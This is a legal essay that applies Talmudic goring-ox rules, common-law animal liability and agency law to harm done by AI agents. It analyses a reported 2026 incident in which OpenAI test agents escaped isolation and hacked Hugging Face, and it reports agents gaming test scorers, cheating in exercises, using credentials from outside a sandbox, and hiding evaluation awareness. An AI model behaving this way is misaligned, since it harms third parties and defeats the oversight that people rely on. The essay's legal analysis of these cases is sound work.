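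Treating an AI as having no will would not generally free its owner from liability, since people pay for damage from pits and fires, which have no will either. The owner might even owe more. If a robot breaks things without anything like aggression, the damage resembles trampling, for which an animal's owner pays in full from the first time. The owner in the warehouse example would then owe 360 for the first incident. But rabbinic law exempts owners from paying for trampling damage in public places, so the owner of a driverless car might owe nothing for a crash on the road.

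The point about engineering is harder to answer, because no one designed the ox's temper, whereas a developer trains an AI system and can test and change it before anyone else uses it. This is a good reason to doubt that the owner alone should pay, though it doesn't show that he should be exempt.

### Wolves, Chihuahuas and the scienter rule

Secular lawyers arrived at the comparison with animals independently. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) says present tort law already treats AI roughly as it treats a dog, because both are objects that can injure people but cannot themselves be responsible.

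The common law distinguishes between wild and domestic animals. In *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, republished by the Future of Life Institute, Scherer (2016) illustrates the difference with a pet called Fang. If Fang is a wolf and kills a neighbor's chickens, his owner is strictly liable, even if Fang had always been tame. If Fang is a Chihuahua, the neighbor generally has to show that the owner knew of his "dangerous propensities" (the scienter rule). Scherer suggests that the law might treat autonomous weapons like wild animals, and AI systems that seem harmless or have a proven safety record like domestic ones. Animals are one of five possible analogies he offers, along with corporations, employees, children and prisoners, and he doesn't choose between them.

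The rule for wolves matches the Mishnah's list of animals that are forewarned from the start. The rules for domestic animals differ more. Suppose courts applied each system to the robot worth 100 that does 360 of damage. The first time, its owner would owe 100 under the Talmud's rule, but nothing under the scienter rule unless the victim could prove negligence. Once he knew the robot was dangerous, he would owe 360 under either rule. If it then broke out through a properly locked gate, he would still owe 360 under the scienter rule, but Maimonides would excuse him.

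In 2009, engineers proposed a framework called "Robots as Animals". Kelley, Schaerer and colleagues revised it in *Liability in Robotics* (2010) to distinguish mainly between dangerous and safe robots. They modelled the revision on dangerous-dog law, which suggests banning or restricting some types of robot as well as making owners pay. Such a restriction can apply before a particular robot has hurt anyone.

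*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes a new law modeled on Britain's Animals Act 1971, with the user as the "keeper" of an AI agent. A user who knew that the agent was dangerous and lost control of it would be strictly liable for the harm that followed. An agent might count as dangerous because it had known criminal features, lacked safeguards, or ran on an open-source model that nobody had tested adequately for misuse. The paper acknowledges a gap in the proposal, since a user whose agent had never behaved dangerously would not know of any danger and so would not be liable.

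That gap comes partly from merging two rules that the Act keeps separate. The keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is liable whatever he knew about that particular animal. The keeper of any other animal is liable only if he knew about the characteristic that made it dangerous, which can appear only in particular circumstances, as with the ox that gores on Sabbaths. If Parliament listed certain kinds of AI agent as dangerous species, a user could not escape liability by pointing to his own agent's clean record.

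All these rules assume that the animal has a keeper. Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, drops that assumption in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026). With two colleagues he sorts AI agents by how dangerous they are and by whether anyone is responsible for them:

| | Someone is responsible | No one is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: an Air Canada chatbot that offered a discount the airline didn't want to honor | Fox: an agent that spread false rumors about a programmer who had rejected its code |
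| More dangerous | Pitbull: a military AI system | Wolf: an agent that empties someone's crypto wallet |

In Scherer's comparison the wolf's owner always pays, but Weinstock uses the wolf to describe AI agents with no owner to sue. He thinks such agents could arise when thousands of them report to one another and no one can trace cause and effect back to a person. Others might keep running after their task is over, like stray dogs. He suggests that a bank's website could turn away any agent that doesn't carry its owner's identity, as a dog does on its collar. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents whose principals have died as feral, notes that nobody in particular is responsible for harm by feral animals, and compares its own technical scheme to a law against abandoning animals. In both proposals, someone has to identify an owner before any rule about oxen or dogs can help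 the victim.

### The agent and its principal

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, rejects the animal analogy in favor of agency law. An agent acts on behalf of a principal, and under the doctrine of *respondeat superior* an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Lior would make the human principal strictly liable for the AI agent in the same way. Lior's use of the word "agent" gives the AI no rights or duties. Lior borrows an example from the legal scholar Jack Balkin, in which a rabbi is the principal, a golem is the agent, and the rabbi is liable for the damage the golem causes.

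Lior argues against the other analogies on the ground that they all lead back to a principal. An animal, a product or a slave cannot pay, so the law makes an owner or keeper liable, who is in effect a principal. On Lior's account, the principal is also the right person to hold liable, because he can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the system, while the victim can do little to protect himself.

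These rules all make a human pay, but they differ in how much, and reducing them to agency loses that difference. Lior's principal would owe the full 360 for the robot's first accident, so a warning would not change the sum. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether first accidents are as hard to foresee as the rabbis thought a first goring was.

Agency law also gives deployers a possible defense when an AI agent does something nobody asked for. An employer can argue that an employee who commits a burglary was not doing his job, and a deployer might say the same about an agent that breaks into a server. Rabbinic law has a similar defense in the principle that "there is no agency for a transgression". If a man sends someone to steal an ox, the thief is liable and the sender is not. According to Nevins, the principle would not protect someone who sends a machine, because the Talmud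 applies it only when the agent has legal obligations of his own and is free to refuse. An AI system has neither the obligations nor the freedom, so the sender is liable.

Kolt (2026), writing about newer AI agents, accepts that agency law can describe the problems they raise but doubts that its usual remedies will work. Monitoring and incentives may fail when agents make decisions that no one can interpret, at great speed and scale. This weakens Lior's claim that the principal is well placed to prevent accidents. It has less effect on the rest of Lior's argument, since a deployer who cannot follow what an agent is doing can still insure against the harm or use the agent less.

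## When would an AI system count as forewarned?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an evaluation group, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents managed to communicate although OpenAI meant to isolate them, and that roughly 700 took part in the attack. Many of the agents had been trying to trick the program that scored their test, usually because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks.

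The known damage was small. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, calls the stolen data, answers to a hacking benchmark, fairly benign. But he counts at least four breaches, and OpenAI took nearly a week to realize its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended. It had switched off some safeguards so the test would measure what the models could really do. Its technical report also describes two earlier episodes. In May, agents used a piece of internal software in unexpected ways to communicate with each other, and in early July, agents compromised the same software and caused an outage.

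Genende used the goring ox to blame OpenAI, but a rabbinic court would have to settle several other questions before deciding whether the company was by then the owner of a forewarned ox. The answers below are inferences from the ancient rules, except where a named author makes the argument.

### A copy, a version or a whole line?

An ox has one body, so it is obvious whose record a goring belongs to. An AI model can run as many copies at once, and it makes more sense to treat the model version as the ox than each copy. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were hundreds of copies of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI used only internally. If each copy were its own ox, its record would have ended when its run did, and hardly any AI system would ever become forewarned. Copies of one version also start with the same weights, the numbers that training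 produces, so the behavior of one is good evidence about the others.

Even then, the July attack might not be enough. Wijk and colleagues date its start to July 11 and say that it wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12. One day would have been enough under Rabbi Meir's rule, but Rabbi Yehuda's requires an ox to gore on three different days, so 700 agents attacking on two days may count as only two of the three gorings.

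The medieval explanation for Yehuda's rule, that the ox may only be ill that day, applies rather well to AI systems. When 700 copies of a model run in the same faulty test, a single mistake in the setup may provoke many of them, so the results are not 700 independent observations.

A harder question is whether a model's record should pass to the next version. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported Anthropic's results from a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running agents. Claude Mythos 5 had used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2. If the record applied to every later version, the owner of Mythos 5.2 would be held responsible for behavior that seems mostly to have disappeared in the newer model.

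Other tests show hardly any change between versions. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published results on how often models cheat in hacking exercises with clear rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain’s safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. If the institute ran each model about as often, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Anyone who knew about GPT-5.4's cheating had fair warning that GPT-5.6 Sol might cheat too.

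A court could presume that an old version's record applies to a new version unless the developer proves otherwise. The Talmud has no such presumption, but Ravina's case comes close. Witnesses recognized the owner of a goring ox but not the ox itself, and their testimony obliged the owner to guard his whole herd.

A warning about some AI models may need to count as a warning about AI models in general. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that all five models in the institute's tests tried to cheat, including two from Anthropic, and that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. This begins to look like knowledge about a species, and the rabbis counted a lion as forewarned even if it had never hurt anyone. The comparison is weaker for ordinary uses of AI, because the institute's rates come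 from hacking exercises and don't measure how often the same models would misbehave while booking flights.

### Does misconduct in a test count?

Under Mishnah Bava Kamma 4:4, an ox trained to fight in a stadium is not put to death for killing a person, because the verse in Exodus applies to an ox that gores, not to one that others cause to gore. Maimonides adds that oxen trained to gore each other do not become forewarned with respect to each other.

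Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, described the July incident in much the same way in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, rejecting the idea that the agent had gone rogue.

This is only partly right. OpenAI asked its agents to break into a test target, but nobody asked them to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that recognized the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway. Hacking the assigned target should not count against a model, just as fighting in the stadium does not count against a fighting ox. But the attack on Hugging Face should count, because it is like the ox leaving the stadium to attack a neighbor's cattle.

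The Mishnah's exemption may be wider than this, though. It applies when the ox kills a person, even though the trainers presumably wanted it to fight other oxen. The translation printed with the mishnah also frees the stadium ox's owner from liability. That would be a strange result for a developer, who does the training, because the rule excuses the animal on the grounds that a human prompted it, which is a poor reason to excuse the human.

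Another obstacle is the Ri's view that a goring counts towards an ox's record only if the owner has to pay for it. A model that breaks the rules inside a sealed test injures nobody, so its owner owes nothing. The outage in early July hit OpenAI's own systems, so OpenAI owed nobody for that either. On this view, OpenAI's model still counted as innocuous when it reached Hugging Face. Under the common law's scienter rule, which depends on what the keeper knew, the same outage would be some of the best evidence against the company.

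If every bad test result made a model forewarned, developers would have a reason not to test. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, although society relies heavily on them to find those risks. The rabbis' rule on confession avoids part of this problem, since an owner who admits a first goring pays nothing. But a court would then need other witnesses to establish a record. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically, with independent researchers investigating or reviewing the serious ones. Those researchers could serve as witnesses if developers gave them access.

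### Does a warning about one harm cover another?

An ox can be forewarned for goring other oxen but innocuous for goring people, or even forewarned for one horn and not the other. OpenAI could similarly argue that its agents were not forewarned for attacking Hugging Face, because before July 11 they had communicated without permission and damaged OpenAI's own systems but had not attacked Hugging Face.

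Whether the earlier trouble counts as a warning depends on how broadly the court describes it. If the court says it showed OpenAI that agents disrupt internal software, an attack on an outside company is a new kind of harm. If the court says it showed that agents get around the controls meant to isolate them, the attack is the same kind of harm on a larger scale. The second description seems better to me because the controls existed to protect outsiders as well as OpenAI.

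The same problem arises in negligence law, which limits liability to foreseeable harm. Abungu (2026) expects developers and operators to argue that they took reasonable care and could not have imagined the outcome. A record of earlier incidents makes this argument harder to believe, but only if the court considers them similar to the new one.

In the Talmud, an ox that gores an ox, a donkey and a camel on successive days becomes forewarned for all three. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) uses the example of New York City's MyCity chatbot, which told business owners that they could take a cut of workers' tips, serve cheese that a rat had nibbled and fire employees for reporting sexual harassment. These mistakes concern three different areas of law, so by analogy the city would have notice that its chatbot gives false legal advice in general, but not that it might,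 say, leak personal data.

A warning can also be limited to certain circumstances. An ox that gored only on Sabbaths still counted as innocuous on weekdays. In its technical report, OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have identified the July behavior as unsafe. A customer could argue that GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore forewarned only for running without those guardrails. That argument is fair if the guardrails work, but a customer who removes them should no longer be able to make it.

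### How could a model become innocuous again?

A forewarned ox becomes innocuous when children can play with it without being gored. The test works because the ox doesn't know it is being tested, whereas a model may well suspect that it is. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

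Suppose a model misbehaves in 39% of cases when it thinks the situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, testers will see misbehavior in only about 1.6% of cases (4% of 39%). The model would seem to have almost stopped misbehaving, even though it hadn't changed. A low rate in a test therefore can't by itself rule out that Mythos 5.2 has kept the old behavior. The example doesn't show that it has, because the 96% and the 3.1% come from different tests, and a model can consider that something might be a test without behaving better because of it.

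Testers cannot rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested, either. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

The July agents, however, cheated even though they knew that a program was scoring them. A model that knows about a test may behave better or may cheat, depending on what it thinks the test rewards.

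Rabbi Yehuda's rejected test, that the ox leave other oxen alone for three days, may suit AI better than the test with the children. For a model, that would mean monitoring a large amount of real work over a long period, more than three days, because a model that misbehaves once in ten thousand tasks will usually complete a thousand without trouble. The monitoring must also be reliable, but the AI Security Institute finds that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

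### Owners, borrowers and buyers

In the July incident, OpenAI built the models, ran them and set the test, so it was the owner under any theory. It was easy to identify once investigators had traced the attack, although Farrar presents the incident as one version of Weinstock's "wolf", a dangerous agent for which nobody is responsible. Ownership is harder to assign when the developer and the deployer are different companies.

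The rabbis distinguished between changing an ox's owner and changing its keeper. In Maimonides' code, a forewarned ox becomes innocuous when its owner sells it or gives it away, but it stays forewarned when he lends it or leaves it with a guard. Bertinoro's explanation is that moving to another owner's domain changes the legal effect of the warning. Applied to AI, the distinction gives these results:

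| How the deployer gets the model | Nearest case for an ox | Is a forewarned model still forewarned? |
|---|---|---|
| Pays to use it on the developer's servers | Hire | Yes |
| Tests it without payment | Unpaid keeping | Yes |
| Downloads a free copy of the weights | Gift | No |
| Buys the model outright | Sale | No |

The third row is the most troubling because a developer could give away a model with a terrible record, and everyone who downloaded it would start with a model that counts as innocuous. This makes some sense for an ox, because the new owner was not in court to hear the testimony and may manage the animal differently, but a downloaded model has the same weights as before, and anyone can read about its record. Farrar notes that responsibility for an open model is diffuse because thousands of developers may copy and modify it, although the original creator might still be liable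 for sharing a malicious model on purpose or for extreme carelessness.

Most business customers fall in the first row. According to a teaching in Hadran's text of Bava Kamma 45, an unpaid keeper, a paid keeper, a borrower and a renter all take the owner's place, and they pay the ransom if a forewarned ox in their care kills someone. Rava adds that if a man agrees to look after an ox that he recognizes as a gorer, we presume he has agreed to stop it from hurting others, but not that he has agreed to protect it from other oxen.

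By this reasoning, a company that deploys a model after reading about its break-ins takes on the duty to contain it, and so does an outside tester. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents the institute had given internet access in one of its tests took sustained action against real people. The institute tests models because they may be dangerous, so it could hardly claim to have thought them innocuous.

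Making the keeper liable *in place of* the owner works poorly when both contributed to the harm. *Acting with AI* (2026) criticizes the habit of blaming either the user or the developer alone, and points out that tort law has long been able to divide liability among several parties. Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the user might be jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the whole sum from either without having to work out which of them had been in charge.

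A Talmudic dispute over the sale of a goring ox bears on what a seller owes a deployer who learns of an AI system's record too late. Rav let the buyer cancel the sale, while Shmuel let the seller answer that he had sold the ox for meat. In Sefaria's text of Bava Kamma 46, the dispute concerns only a buyer who buys oxen for both plowing and slaughter, at a time when meat is so expensive that the price doesn't reveal which he wanted. Shmuel puts the burden of proof on the buyer.

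A goring ox can still be sold for meat, and a model that breaks into computers can still be sold to security firms, which pay for that ability. If an accounting firm bought the model, it obviously wanted it for office work and should get its money back. If the buyer does both office work and security testing, Shmuel's seller can answer that he sold the model for security testing. But this argument is only about the price, and it doesn't help a victim who wasn't part of the sale.

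In some cases the ox analogy may not apply, because the AI's output may count as the company's own act. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, describes a German ruling from June 2026 that Google is liable for the AI summaries in its search results. The court treated the summaries as Google's own expression and rejected the defense that users could check them. Under rabbinic law, Google would then get no discount for a first offense, because a person always counts as forewarned for damage he does himself.

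### When the first harm is the worst

A warning system works best when the early harms are small. An ox can kill only a limited number of animals before someone stops it, so waiting for three gorings to establish that it is dangerous is tolerable. One of the investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the July attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one we get. If it is the last, a law that requires three incidents before an AI system counts as forewarned is useless against the most serious harms.

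Suppose an innocuous model's first serious accident does $500 million of damage. If the ox is a model version worth $10 billion, the owner owes half the damage, $250 million. If the ox is a single running copy, the owner owes only the copy's value, say $1,000. What counts as the ox can therefore matter more than whether it is forewarned.

Legislators could avoid the problem by listing dangerous kinds of AI in advance, as the Mishnah lists lions and bears. This seems right for systems that could do enormous harm, but it gives up learning from each system's own record.

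Even an owner liable for full damages can pay only what it has. If a forewarned model has a one in a hundred chance each year of causing a $500 million accident, the expected harm is $5 million a year. But a deployer with $20 million can lose at most that amount, so its expected payment is $200,000 a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. The deployer's assets limit what it pays, much as the Talmud limits half damages to the value of the ox.

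Insurance would help up to the policy limit. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, treat its availability as one of the main questions for AI law, because it will affect how much liability is reasonable to impose. Ramakrishnan thinks liability after the event is inadequate by itself and argues for regulation beforehand. Rabbi Natan's ban on keeping a vicious dog in the house is a small example of such regulation, since it applies before anyone is bitten, whatever the owner can afford.

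### Rules that need no warning

Several lawyers would drop the requirement of a warning. Porcaro proposes treating advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, like blasting with dynamite, where people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes a similar case and compares developing frontier AI to keeping wild animals. Under either proposal, OpenAI would owe full damages for the first break-in, and a court would not need to consider the outage in early July.

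Porcaro admits that the fit with existing law is imperfect. American courts have usually applied the doctrine to activities that risk physical injury or property damage, but the July agents took data. He thinks judges might extend the doctrine, particularly when a cyberattack also causes physical harm, or state legislatures could act.

An essay in Lawfare objects to both strict liability and the wild-animal analogy because they draw attention away from the people who build AI. The essay argues for negligence instead, which makes a court examine what those people did. In the July case, OpenAI had switched off safeguards, had seen two earlier episodes and was slow to notice the attack, so Hugging Face might well win on negligence alone.

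The harder case is a developer that took every reasonable precaution and still lost control of its agents. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (October 2026), the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Maimonides' rule for the forewarned ox can also leave victims uncompensated, since an owner who locked the gate properly pays nothing. Strict liability closes this gap, but it makes careful developers pay as well as careless ones.

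Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, by contrast, an injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker knew about the defect or was careless. The Directive covers software, and member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026. The European think tank interface expects product liability law to apply to AI agents, though it may be hard to decide whether the developer or the user should answer for harm that neither foresaw.

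The maker's knowledge matters only indirectly, through a defense. A maker can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product went on sale or while the maker still controlled it. Not having heard of the problem is no defense. Unlike testimony about an ox, which binds only the ox's owner, a published report about one company's agents could therefore weaken the defense for every other company.

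The Directive would not have helped Hugging Face. It compensates only natural persons, and OpenAI had never put on sale the research model that did much of the hacking.
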